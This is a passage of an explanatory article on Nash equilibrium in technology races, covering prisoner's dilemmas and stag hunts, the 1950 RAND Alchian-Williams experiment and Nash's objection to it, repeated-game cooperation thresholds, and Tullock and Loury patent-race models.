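# Nash equilibrium in technology races: why stable outcomes can be bad for everyone

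## What a Nash equilibrium says and leaves out

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player in a game, where no player can gain by changing only their own choice. The concept comes from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. A game can be a hand of poker, a price war or an arms race. It has players, the choices open to each of them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. The payoff is a number that stands for whatever the player cares about, such as money, prestige or safety.

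In a technology race, several firms, laboratories or states pursue the same advance, and each gains by arriving early. Each can race as fast as possible or hold back for the sake of safety, quality or savings. How much a player gains by racing depends on what its rivals do. Racing by everyone can be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player has a reason to slow down alone, even when all of them would be better off slowing down together.

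John Nash developed the concept as a graduate student at Princeton. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) takes barely a page to define it and prove that equilibria exist, and *Non-Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1951) gives the fuller theory. He shared the 1994 Nobel Prize in economics for this work.

### The definition and the existence theorem

Write uᵢ for the payoff to player i, eᵢ for that player's choice at the equilibrium, and e₋ᵢ for the choices of all the others. The choices form a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every choice sᵢ open to that player,

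uᵢ(eᵢ, e₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, e₋ᵢ).

The left side is player i's payoff when everybody keeps to the equilibrium, and the right side is player i's payoff after departing from it alone. A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the most, given what the others do. At a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. *The Nash equilibrium* (Holt and Roth, 2004) suggests an informal check called an announcement test. At an equilibrium, nobody would want to reconsider if all the players announced their choices at the same moment.

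The inequality allows ties. In an example from Nash's 1951 paper, two players receive 1 each if both choose their first option and nothing otherwise. Both players choosing the second option is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still receives nothing. Nash noted that this equilibrium is unstable.

A more serious worry is that the definition holds the other players' choices fixed. Augustin Cournot reasoned the same way in 1838 when he analysed markets with a few sellers, and later readers objected that a manager who changes output can hardly expect a rival's output to stay the same. Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, traces the answer to the mathematician John von Neumann. A choice, or strategy, can be a complete plan that specifies a move for every situation the player might meet, such as "hold back until the rival races, then race".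 The definition fixes the rival's plan, but that plan can include reactions. The same definition therefore covers repeated games, in which the same players play many times and can respond to past choices.

Some games have no equilibrium in which every player makes a definite choice. For example, a taxpayer who is sure of an audit files honestly, but an inspector who is sure of honesty skips the audit to save its cost. A taxpayer who is sure of no audit then cheats, which makes the inspector want to audit again. The only stable outcome is a pair of probabilities, one for auditing and one for cheating. Nash called the basic options pure strategies and a probability distribution over them a mixed strategy. He proved that every finite game, meaning one with finitely many players who each have finitely many pure strategies, has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. At an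 equilibrium, a player mixes only among options with equal expected payoffs against the others' strategies, because the player would drop any option with a lower payoff.

The 1951 proof uses a rule for adjusting any combination of mixed strategies. The rule is based on how much each player would gain by switching to each pure strategy, counting a loss as zero, and it shifts some probability towards the strategies that show a gain. In any mix, at least one strategy in use earns no more than the mix's average, so it shows no gain, and its share must shrink whenever another strategy does show one. If the rule leaves a combination unchanged, then nobody can gain by switching, so the combination is an equilibrium. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous rule mapping a space of this kind into itself leaves at least one point unchanged, so an equilibrium exists. The proof does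 not show that players who adjust in this way would reach one.

### Two firms and one changed payoff

Suppose two firms, A and B, are developing the same product. If both hold back, each earns 3. If both race, each earns 2, because rushing costs money and neither gets ahead. If only one races, it earns 4 and the other earns 1. Each cell lists A's payoff first, then B's.

| | B holds back | B races |
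|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A earns 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A earns 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning it is A's best response whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms race. This is the only equilibrium because in every other cell, a firm that is holding back would gain 1 by racing.

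Each firm gets 2 when both race, but would get 3 if both held back. Economists call an outcome Pareto-dominated when another available outcome is better for at least one player and worse for none, so mutual racing is Pareto-dominated by mutual restraint. Mutual restraint is also the joint optimum, the outcome with the largest total payoff. The total is 6, compared with 4 when both race and 5 when only one does. A game in which racing is dominant for each player, yet both do better if both hold back, is a prisoner's dilemma. Nash's 1951 paper contains one with harsher payoffs. Each player loses 1 at the only equilibrium and would gain 1 if both switched strategies, but a player who switches alone loses 10.

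Being free of Pareto dominance is a modest merit. *Efficiency of Classical and Quantum Games Equilibria* points out that every cell of the prisoner's dilemma except the equilibrium has it. That includes the two lopsided cells, where one firm gets 4 and the other gets 1, because any change that helps one firm hurts the other. Each firm still does best when it races alone, so although both prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, each has an incentive to break it. Even so, people who play the game for money in laboratories often hold back to some degree.

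Now cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5 and leave everything else alone.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A races | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, earning 2 instead of 1. But if B holds back, A now earns 3 by holding back too and only 2.5 by racing. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both firms race and one in which both hold back, and both firms prefer the second. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone.

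In the stag hunt, a firm's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose A thinks that B will hold back with probability p. On average, A then earns 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, by holding back and 2.5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 0.5p, by racing. Holding back earns more only when p is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds A is indifferent, and the game has a third, mixed equilibrium in which each firm holds back with that probability. A firm that would prefer both to hold back may therefore race because it is only 60 per cent sure that its rival will hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, trust would not have helped, because racing earned 1 more whatever the rival did.

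A penalty of 1.5 on a firm that races alone turns the first table into the second. If the penalty applied to every firm that races, mutual racing would give each firm only 0.5, and holding back would become the dominant strategy.

### Why most equilibria are inefficient

When players can adjust their choices by small steps, a Nash equilibrium normally leaves all of them worse off than they could be, as in the prisoner's dilemma. The loss does not depend on specially chosen payoffs.

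Let firm 1 choose a speed x₁ and firm 2 a speed x₂, and look at an interior equilibrium, one at which each firm could go a little faster or a little slower. For small changes dx₁ and dx₂, the change in firm 1's payoff is

du₁ = (∂u₁/∂x₁) dx₁ + (∂u₁/∂x₂) dx₂.

At the equilibrium, firm 1's speed x₁ is already its best choice given firm 2's speed, so the derivative of firm 1's payoff with respect to x₁ is zero, and a small change in x₁ barely affects that payoff. The derivative with respect to firm 2's speed is generally not zero, because firm 2 considered only its own payoff when choosing that speed. The same holds with the firms exchanged. If each firm's speed hurts the other, both gain when both slow down a little, because each loses almost nothing from its own slowdown and benefits more from its rival's.

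Suppose two firms choose speeds x₁ and x₂. Firm 1 earns 10 + 8x₁ − x₁² − 4x₂, and firm 2 earns 10 + 8x₂ − x₂² − 4x₁. Each firm does best at a speed of 4 whatever the other does, and at that speed both earn 10. If both slow to 3.9, each loses 0.01 from its own change and gains 0.4 from the other's, so each earns 10.39. Their combined payoff is highest when both choose a speed of 2 and earn 14 each. The whole loss comes from an externality, an effect of one player's choice on others that is not part of that player's own payoff.

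*Inefficiency of Nash Equilibria* (Dubey 1983; journal version Dubey 1986) proves the general result. In games with smooth payoffs, apart from rare exceptions that even a tiny change in the payoffs would remove, an equilibrium can be Pareto-efficient only if at least one player's choice is at a corner of their set of options. In one of Dubey's examples, two players jointly pick a point in a square. One chooses its horizontal position and the other its vertical position, and each wants the point to be near their own target. If the targets are (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, 0.8), the first player chooses 0.2 and the second chooses 0.8, so the point lands at (0.2, 0.8), 0.6 from both targets. Both players would prefer the middle of the square, which is only 0.42 from each target.

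The theorem does not determine whether an equilibrium at a corner is efficient. In a game with a short list of options, a corner is a pure strategy. Mutual restraint in the stag hunt is efficient and stays so if all the payoffs shift slightly, while mutual racing in the prisoner's dilemma is inefficient and equally robust. Real races also have corners. A laboratory that is already working at its physical limit, and would go faster if it could, gives up something substantial by slowing down, so the argument from small changes no longer settles the matter for that laboratory.

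The size of the loss varies from game to game. In *Worst-case Equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed measuring it by comparing the total in the worst equilibrium with the best total the system could reach. For the two firms above, that ratio is 4 to 6 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, although in the stag hunt the firms could reach 6 and neither would then have a reason to change its choice.

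### What the definition leaves out

A game can have several equilibria, and the definition does not determine which one the players will reach. Nash remarked in 1950 that when one player's gain is always the other's loss, all equilibria of a two-player game give the players the same payoffs, but that in other games they need not. Another of Nash's 1951 examples has one equilibrium that pays the players 1 and 2 and another that pays them 2 and 1. He added that empirical tests showed a tendency towards the equilibrium that favours the second player, which one could not have derived from the definition. Myerson gives the standard account, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, that anything drawing the players' attention to one equilibrium, such as a custom or a shared history, can bring it about because each player then expects the others to choose it. A credible public promise might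 in this way move two firms in a stag hunt from racing to restraint without changing any payoffs. It would not do so in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, because a firm that believed the promise would earn more by racing.

The definition also doesn't describe how players reach an equilibrium. Holt and Roth report that behaviour settles quickly on the equilibrium in some laboratory games, while in others the equilibrium remains a poor predictor however long people play. In *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) observed that the adjustment procedure in Nash's proof fails to converge to an equilibrium. They proved that this is a special case of a broader failure, which affects any adjustment process that meets a minimal set of requirements, and concluded that Nash equilibrium is an incomplete description of how players may behave in the long run.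 This problem hardly affects a game as small as the prisoner's dilemma, where anyone who notices which option has the higher payoff will end up racing, but it matters more for races with many players and many options.

The definition also considers only changes that one player makes alone. Nash's theory assumes that players form no coalitions, whereas von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of games with many players was based on the coalitions that players form. A stricter concept, the strong Nash equilibrium, requires that no group of any size can change its choices together so that some member gains and none loses, while everyone outside the group keeps the same choices. Mutual racing fails this test in both of the tables above, because the two players would gain by holding back together. Mutual restraint passes it in the stag hunt, but the prisoner's dilemma has no strong equilibrium.

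Even if a group could gain by moving together, the move may not last. If two firms in the stag hunt agree to hold back, neither wants to break the agreement, and Holt and Roth describe a Nash equilibrium as a self-enforcing agreement in this sense. In the prisoner's dilemma, each firm has a reason to cheat on the same agreement from the first day, so it needs outside enforcement, such as a court or a treaty. Game theorists following Nash prefer to model such enforcement as additional moves and payoffs, then look for the equilibrium of the larger game.

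Finally, the calculation includes only the players' payoffs, not anyone else's welfare. The players' joint optimum can therefore be bad for society, as a price cartel shows. Suppose two firms sell the same good, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 12 minus the total number of units they put on the market. Buyers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they pay. The social optimum is the outcome with the largest total gain, counting people outside the game (here, the buyers) as well as the players.

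| Units sold by each firm | Price | Profit of each firm | Gain to buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (cartel) | 6 | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| 4 (Nash equilibrium) | 4 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| 6 (social optimum) | 0 | 0 | 72 | 72 |

When its rival sells 4 units, a firm does best to sell 4 too, so 4 each is the equilibrium. Both firms would prefer to sell 3 each at a higher price. But a firm that sells 4 while the other sells 3 earns 20 and leaves the other 15, so the choice between 3 and 4 units is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in the first table. For the firms, the equilibrium is a failure to cooperate, but if they did cooperate, buyers would lose 14, more than the 4 the firms would gain between them. Competition law in many countries forbids such agreements for that reason.

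A payoff table that includes only the racers cannot show whether a race is harmful. If speed mostly benefits outsiders, through lower prices or earlier cures, an agreement among the racers to slow down may be a cartel. If speed endangers outsiders, the equilibrium is worse for society than for the racers, and even the pace that is best for the racers as a group may be too fast.

### The case for using it anyway

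Nash equilibrium leaves out a lot, and people in experiments regularly depart from it, so its use needs a defence. Myerson concedes that people are not perfectly rational, but argues that assuming they are is useful for finding flaws in institutions. If the people in a model are foolish and end up badly off, it is unclear whether the institution needs reform or the people need educating. If they understand their situation, pursue their own interests competently and still end up badly off, the institution is at fault. Any prediction that is not a Nash equilibrium includes at least one person who could do better simply by being better informed about their own interests. Myerson does not claim that equilibrium is therefore the only sound basis for social analysis, and his argument does not show that people will actually play the equilibrium. It does apply directly to technology races. Where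 racing is the equilibrium among competent players, explaining the danger to them will not be enough, because they may understand it and race anyway.

Holt and Roth add that the concept is useful even where it predicts badly. People may cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, but their cooperation tends to be fragile because it is not an equilibrium, and the analysis shows in advance where it will come under strain.

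Their main illustration is a race. American federal appeals judges wanted to hire the best law students as clerks, and each could gain by making offers slightly before the others. The offers crept earlier until judges were hiring two years ahead, based only on first-year grades, which suited neither the judges nor the students. The judges tried a moratorium on hiring that ended the day after Labor Day in 2003. Holt and Roth, writing soon afterwards, expected that it would not be enough, because a moratorium alone did not sufficiently change the incentive to move first. Hospitals had faced the same problem in the 1940s, when they were hiring medical students more than a year before graduation. They now fill their posts through a clearinghouse, where graduates rank the places they want. Roth's studies of American and British clearinghouses found that their survival depends largely on whether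 their rules make it an equilibrium for employers and applicants to take part, and whether they produce matches that no employer and applicant would both rather leave for each other.

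## The first prisoner's dilemma experiment, RAND 1950

In January 1950, while Nash was still a graduate student, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher tested his equilibrium concept on real people at the RAND Corporation. They were among the mathematicians and other academics RAND had recruited after the Second World War to study military strategy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), they wanted to know whether people would learn to reach a Nash equilibrium when they could not make binding agreements and one player's gain was not always the other's loss.

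The experimenters chose a game that was a hard test of the theory, because its only equilibrium pays both players much less than they could earn by cooperating. Truth on the Market's *Armen Alchian Plays Prisoners Dilemma* (2008) names the players as Armen Alchian, an economist, and John Williams. Williams headed RAND's mathematics division. The two played the game 100 times in a row and communicated only through their moves. In these experiments, "cooperating" means holding back and "defecting" means racing. The payoffs are in US cents, with Alchian's first.

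| | Williams cooperates | Williams defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alchian cooperates | ½, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Alchian defects | 1, −1 | 0, ½ |

Defecting is the dominant strategy for both men, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. But when both cooperate, Williams earns twice as much as Alchian. The online essay *Fairness vs Goodness* is about this inequality.

The game did not yet have its name. The mathematician Albert Tucker, who taught Nash at Princeton, invented the story of the prisoners to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Two suspects sit in separate cells, and a prosecutor offers each of them freedom for confessing if the other stays silent. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer sentences if both confess than if both stay silent.

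### What Alchian and Williams did

Playing the equilibrium for all 100 rounds would have earned Alchian nothing and Williams 50 cents, while steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Roth's *On the Early History of Experimental Economics* (1993) reports that they earned 40 and 65 cents. Stanford University's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment*, which draws on William Poundstone's book about the game, reports that Alchian cooperated 68 times and Williams 78 times. Only one division of the 100 rounds among the four possible outcomes fits both the earnings and the cooperation counts.

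| Outcome | Rounds | Alchian's earnings | Williams's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 60 | 30 | 60 |
| Only Alchian cooperated | 8 | −8 | 16 |
| Only Williams cooperated | 18 | 18 | −18 |
| Both defected | 14 | 0 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 65 |

Both men kept a log of comments on each move. Alchian at first expected both to defect, while Williams saw that cooperation would pay and began cooperating. After about ten rounds both were cooperating, but Alchian still defected occasionally because he was unhappy that Williams earned more. Williams retaliated in the following round. In his log, Williams complained that Alchian "can't stand success" and called him a "stinker" and an "opportunist".

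The comments show that both men understood the value of cooperating but disagreed about how to share the gains. If Alchian had defected alone in 20 rounds and both had cooperated in the other 80, each would have earned 60 cents. Alchian did defect alone in 18 rounds, but because the two could not talk, Williams could not know whether Alchian was claiming a fairer share or starting to defect more often. Williams defected 22 times, partly in retaliation.

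Alchian and Williams also realised that neither could punish a defection in round 100, and Alchian wanted to start defecting before Williams did. Both cooperated in every round from 83 to 98. Alchian defected in round 99, and both defected in round 100.

Flood and Dresher concluded that people do not generally choose Nash equilibrium strategies. They thought that splitting the difference would better explain behaviour in such games. Flood applied this principle to ordinary bargains, such as the sale of a used car, in his 1958 article *Some Experimental Games*. Based on one of the article's experiments, he thought that people who play the same game repeatedly start near an equilibrium and then look for a better one. A single round of the prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium, but repeated rounds may have one, depending on how the rounds are linked, as Nash pointed out.

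### Nash's objection

Flood and Dresher showed Nash a draft of their report, and he replied that the experiment did not test his theory in the way they thought. He said the two players had played "one large multimove game", with too much interaction between the rounds to treat them as 100 separate trials. A strategy in the large game is a plan for all 100 rounds, including how to react to the other player's moves.

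Nash agreed that constant defection was still the only exact equilibrium of the 100-round game, but he described a pair of strategies that comes very close to being one. Each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every remaining round, a strategy game theorists now call the grim trigger. If Williams follows it, Alchian does best by cooperating for 99 rounds and defecting in the last, which earns him 50½ cents instead of 50. Williams can likewise gain only one cent on top of his dollar. Under constant defection, each would earn 50 cents less than if both cooperated throughout.

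Nash thought that 100 rounds were too many for anyone to reason back from the end. He expected people to play roughly as they would in a game with no fixed end, apart from "a little flurry of aggressiveness at the end". Rounds 99 and 100 fit that description. He was surprised that the two men had earned so little, and wrote, "One would have thought them more rational."

Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comment but kept their own interpretation. Nash was right that the experiment could not show what people do in a single prisoner's dilemma, because a player who cooperates to keep a profitable relationship going looks the same as one who cooperates on principle. But even with all the rounds treated as one large game, the theory did not predict the result, since the exact equilibrium was to defect throughout and neither player came close to doing that. One pair of players could not establish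 more than this, and Roth calls the experiment very exploratory, though he adds that later researchers have often found the same mixture of partial cooperation and partial failure.

Nash also suggested a better test. The experimenters could rotate the players among different opponents and keep everyone's choices secret until the end, which would break the link between rounds. In 1954 he and three co-authors repeated the advice after running their own experiments, in which people who stayed together tended to treat a run of games as a single, more complicated game.

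### Why a known last round undoes cooperation

The exact equilibrium of the 100-round game is found by backward induction, which starts with the last round. No rounds follow round 100, so both players defect, as they would in a single game. Since both will defect in round 100 whatever happens, cooperating in round 99 cannot earn a reward in round 100, and both defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players defect throughout the game.

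A slightly different argument shows that no system of threats can avoid this. Suppose some equilibrium included cooperation, and consider the last round in which anyone cooperates. A player who cooperates in that round could earn more in it by defecting. The rival was already going to defect in every later round, so no punishment could leave the player worse off. The player would therefore gain by switching alone, which cannot happen at an equilibrium. The argument holds for any finite number of rounds.

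The argument for defecting in every round, however, depends on a long chain of beliefs. A player has to expect the rival to defect in the last round, to expect the rival to have worked out the same thing, and so on for every earlier round. Someone who thinks the rival will cooperate until round 90 does best to cooperate until round 89, not to defect from the start. The mathematician Howard Raiffa ran informal experiments at about the same time as Flood and Dresher, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither his trained nor his untrained players followed backward induction. According to Poundstone, Flood and Dresher had hoped that somebody would resolve the conflict with a better theory, but nobody did.

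### When nobody knows which round is last

Backward induction starts from the last round, so it doesn't work if the players never know whether the current round is the last. In that case, the threat of retaliation may be enough to support cooperation.

Take the two firms whose payoffs were 4 for racing alone, 3 each when both hold back, 2 each when both race, and 1 for holding back alone. After every round there is a chance δ that another round follows. Both firms use the grim trigger, so each holds back until the other races and then races for ever. If firm A holds back throughout, it expects to earn

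3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If it races now, it earns 4 in this round, and firm B races in every round after that. A's best response is to keep racing too, so it expects to earn

4 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ).

Holding back is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ, so

δ ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = ½.

If A races, it gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. It therefore holds back only if it expects at least one more round on average, which requires the chance of another round to be at least one half. The payoff of 1 for holding back alone does not affect this condition, because neither firm holds back alone while both follow the plan. No other threat would lower the threshold, because a firm can always get 2 per round by racing, so permanent mutual racing is the worst punishment a rival can impose.

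Cooperation can be stable only if the chance of another round is at least the gain from racing alone instead of cooperating, divided by the difference in payoff between racing alone and mutual racing. This threshold is one half for Alchian's payoffs and two thirds for Williams's. Williams earned more than Alchian from cooperation, but he also had more to gain from breaking it.

A firm that values next year's money less than this year's needs an even higher chance of another round for cooperation to hold. If another round follows with probability 0.6, but a firm values that round's payoff at only 80 per cent of today's, the two multiply to 0.48, and cooperation fails. Nash had already noted that a chance of stopping and "interest on utility" have the same effect.

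Slow detection also raises the threshold. If B takes k rounds to notice that A is racing, A collects the extra 1 in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ ½. δ must then be at least 0.71 with a delay of two rounds and at least 0.87 with a delay of five. Two firms that cannot see inside each other's laboratories may therefore be unable to sustain restraint that would hold if they could.

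### The folk theorem and its price

Mutual restraint is only one of many equilibria in a game without a fixed end. Under the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew the result before anyone published it, almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if players care enough about future payoffs and each player's average payoff is higher than what that player could guarantee regardless of what the others do.

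Each of the two firms can guarantee itself 2 per round by racing. Suppose both hold back in two rounds out of three, and A races alone in every third round. A then averages 3⅓ and B averages 2⅓. B would prefer equal treatment, but it still does better than if both always raced, so it accepts the arrangement if breaking it would lead to permanent racing by both. The same threat could support the reverse arrangement in B's favour.

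Racing in every round also remains an equilibrium for both firms, however likely another round is. If B always races, A gets 1 in any round when it holds back and 2 in any round when it races. Repetition therefore makes restraint possible but does not make it likely, and two firms that have always raced may go on racing even though both know a better equilibrium exists. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin wrote in 1993 that the theory of repeated games "does not make sharp predictions".

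The online essay *Most Prisoner’s Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems* argues that the large number of equilibria can itself cause conflict, since each player may hold out for the one that suits them best. Two players who both use grim triggers but demand incompatible shares can end up defecting forever. Alchian and Williams had a dispute of this kind, but their cooperation survived because Williams punished a defection and then went back to cooperating. If he had used the grim trigger, Alchian's next attempt to take a larger share would have ended their cooperation permanently.

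### What later experiments found

The first follow-ups to the RAND experiment gave conflicting results. Lave (1960), in *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, reviewed recent experiments for RAND and found low levels of cooperation, although other techniques produced higher levels. He attributed the contradictions to differences in method between economists and psychologists.

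Later experimenters made the ending uncertain by using a random draw after each round to decide whether the pair played again. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Pedro Dal Bó compared these games with games of fixed length, using many players per session so that people could learn from experience. The prospect of further rounds significantly reduced defection, and the size of the effect closely matched the theory.

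In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette then tested the condition derived above by comparing games in which cooperation could be an equilibrium with games in which it could not. Where it could not, cooperation fell with experience until it was rare. Earlier researchers had found the same decline in single prisoner's dilemmas, which supports Nash's view that linking the rounds had changed what the RAND experiment measured. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, some groups learned to cooperate as they gained experience, and others did not.

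The folk theorem allows both results. To see why one might be more common than the other, suppose firm A is choosing between the grim trigger and racing throughout, and thinks B will use the grim trigger with probability p. With the payoffs 4, 3, 2, 1, the grim trigger earns A more only if p is greater than (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is 0.5, A has to be certain that B will use the grim trigger. At 0.6, A needs to be more than 67 per cent sure, at 0.75 more than 33 per cent, and at 0.9 more than 11 per cent. Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which the future has to be long enough to outweigh each firm's doubts about the other.

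Laboratory subjects respond to this margin. Pooling data from many experiments on games with uncertain endings, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, found that cooperation is more common where it can be an equilibrium, but that this alone does not lead most people to cooperate. Cooperation rates are high only where cooperating is still the better choice for someone with serious doubts about the other player. In a technology race, then, a chance of future dealings just above the theoretical threshold is unlikely to be enough for cooperation.

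Cooperation also depends on how quickly players can react, even when everyone knows when the game will end. In one set of experiments, pairs played for 60 seconds and could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, earning money continuously. With most of the payoffs tested, the median rate of mutual cooperation was 90 per cent or more, over double the rate when pairs played the same games in eight separate steps. A player who can respond at once leaves a defector almost no time to profit, and the last moment, when a defection would go unpunished, is too short to be worth much. Backward induction does not take the size of that gain into account.

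Doubt about the other player cannot explain every departure from the theory. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021) had people play against a computer and told them it used the grim trigger. This removed any uncertainty about the opponent's plan and any reason to be kind to it, so each person faced a calculation with a correct answer. People cooperated more in the first round when another round was more likely, as the theory predicts, but overall they cooperated more than it predicts. Some defected after a run of cooperation, apparently gambling that the game was about to end. Others went back to cooperating after they had defected, which could only lower their payoff because the computer would defect in every remaining round. Across two student groups and a broader online group, only 1 to 3 per cent of people behaved exactly as the theory prescribes, and 3 to 8 per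 cent did so at least 95 per cent of the time.

Equilibrium analysis predicts the direction in which incentives push people more reliably than it predicts what a particular person will do in a particular round. It correctly predicts that cooperation will fall when the future matters less, but almost nobody in these experiments played the equilibrium move every time. Forecasting a race between two or three firms is closer to predicting one person's move, because the outcome depends on a handful of decision-makers, too few for individual mistakes to average out.

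## The patent race

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention for a limited period, so firms working on the same invention compete for a single prize. In most of the games so far, a player could only race or hold back, but a firm that wants a patent also decides how much to spend. The loss from racing can range from very little to almost the full value of the prize.

Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation*, devised a way to identify patent races and found that they are common, particularly in information technology. The winners did more follow-on research than the losers, so winning one race may also help a firm in the next.

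### A contest for a fixed prize

Suppose two firms compete for a patent worth 100. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending, so a firm that spends 30 while its rival spends 10 has a 75% chance of winning. The loser gets nothing back. Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock. As Chowdhury and colleagues point out, most people encounter it as a raffle, where a player's chance depends on their share of the tickets.

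If firm 1 spends x and firm 2 spends y, firm 1 expects to earn

100x/(x + y) − x.

Firm 1 maximizes its expected profit when one more unit of spending adds exactly 1 to its expected winnings. Setting the derivative to zero gives 100y/(x + y)² = 1, or (x + y)² = 100y. Firm 2's condition is (x + y)² = 100x. Both conditions can hold only if x = y, which gives 4x² = 100x, so each firm spends 25. Each then has a 50% chance of winning and an expected profit of 50 − 25 = 25.

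If both spent 5, each would still win half the time and would expect 45. In this model one firm always gets the patent, so the extra 40 they spend in total at 25 each gains them nothing jointly. But if one firm spends 5, the other's best response is to spend about 17. It then expects 60, and its rival expects 17. If the firms could choose only between 5 and 25, the payoffs would be as follows, with firm 1's first.

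| | Firm 2 spends 5 | Firm 2 spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 spends 5 | 45, 45 | 11.7, 58.3 |
| Firm 1 spends 25 | 58.3, 11.7 | 25, 25 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If the same two firms expected to meet in further races, the threat of permanent racing could keep both spending only 5, as long as the chance of another race was at least 0.4. If the firms can spend any amount, neither has a dominant strategy. A firm's best response to a rival that spends y is 10√y − y, which rises until the rival spends 25 and then falls. It is 16 when the rival spends 64, and zero when the rival spends 100 or more.

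The waste comes from an externality. When both firms spend 25, spending one more unit raises a firm's chance of winning by about one percentage point, which is worth 1 and just covers the cost. The rival's chance falls by the same amount, so the rival loses 1, but the firm has no reason to count that loss.

The same calculation works for n firms. If total spending is S and one firm spends x, that firm maximizes its expected profit when 100(S − x)/S² = 1. When all the firms spend the same amount, S = nx, so x = 100(n − 1)/n². Total spending is then 100(n − 1)/n, and each firm's expected profit is 100/n − 100(n − 1)/n² = 100/n².

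| Firms | Each spends | Total spending | Each expects | All firms together expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 33.3 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 10 |

As more firms join the race, each spends less, but their combined spending rises. Ten firms together spend 90 per cent of the patent's value.

### When spending brings the invention forward

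A firm that spends more on research usually improves its odds of success and finishes sooner. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models this with n identical firms. Each firm makes a single payment x at the start, which determines its rate of discovery h(x). At a rate of 0.2 a year, a firm working alone would wait five years on average. Spending more raises the rate, but beyond some level each further unit raises it by less. The first firm to succeed takes the whole reward. Firms discount future income at a rate r because they value early income more than late income.

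Write W for the value of the reward at the moment of discovery and a for the combined rate of all the rivals. A firm's expected profit is then

W × h/(a + h) × (a + h)/(a + h + r) − x = Wh/(a + h + r) − x.

The fraction h/(a + h) is the chance of being first, and (a + h)/(a + h + r) is the discount for the time that passes before anyone succeeds. If delay didn't reduce the value of the prize, r would be zero, and if the rate were also proportional to spending, the formula would become the simple contest again.

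Suppose two firms compete with W = 100 and r = 0.1, and a firm that spends x reaches a rate of √(x/300). At the equilibrium, each firm spends 12 and reaches a rate of 0.2, so the invention arrives after 2.5 years on average. Each firm's expected payoff is 100 × 0.2/0.5 − 12 = 28. If both spent 5, which is very close to the joint optimum, the invention would take 3.9 years on average, but each firm's expected payoff would be 31.

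Faster research brings the reward forward, which is a real gain, but it also makes the firm more likely to collect it, which is a loss to the rival. In the example, the last unit a firm spends earns it 1 and costs its rival two thirds, so the pair gains only one third. Loury proved that, with any fixed number of competing firms, each one spends more than would be best for the group, because a rival's speed always lowers a firm's expected profit and each firm treats the others' speed as given. Loury calls the better level the social optimum, but his calculation covers only the reward and the research costs, so it is the firms' joint optimum.

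Racing is less wasteful here than in the contest with a fixed date. At the equilibrium the two firms together earn 56, slightly more than the 55 one firm would earn alone, because two moderate research efforts are more productive than a single large one.

If a third firm joins, each firm cuts its spending from 12 to 10. The average wait falls from 2.5 years to 1.8, and each firm's expected profit falls from 28 to 18. Loury found the same pattern in general. With more rivals, a firm is more likely to lose the money it commits up front, so it commits less, but the invention still comes sooner.

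Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, a reformulation that borrows Loury's title, changed how firms pay. Apart from a fixed cost F at the start, each firm pays x a year until somebody makes the discovery, and then all the payments stop. Loury's assumption suits a firm that must build a laboratory before it can begin, while Lee and Wilde's suits one whose main expense is salaries. Expected profit becomes

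(Wh − x)/(a + h + r) − F.

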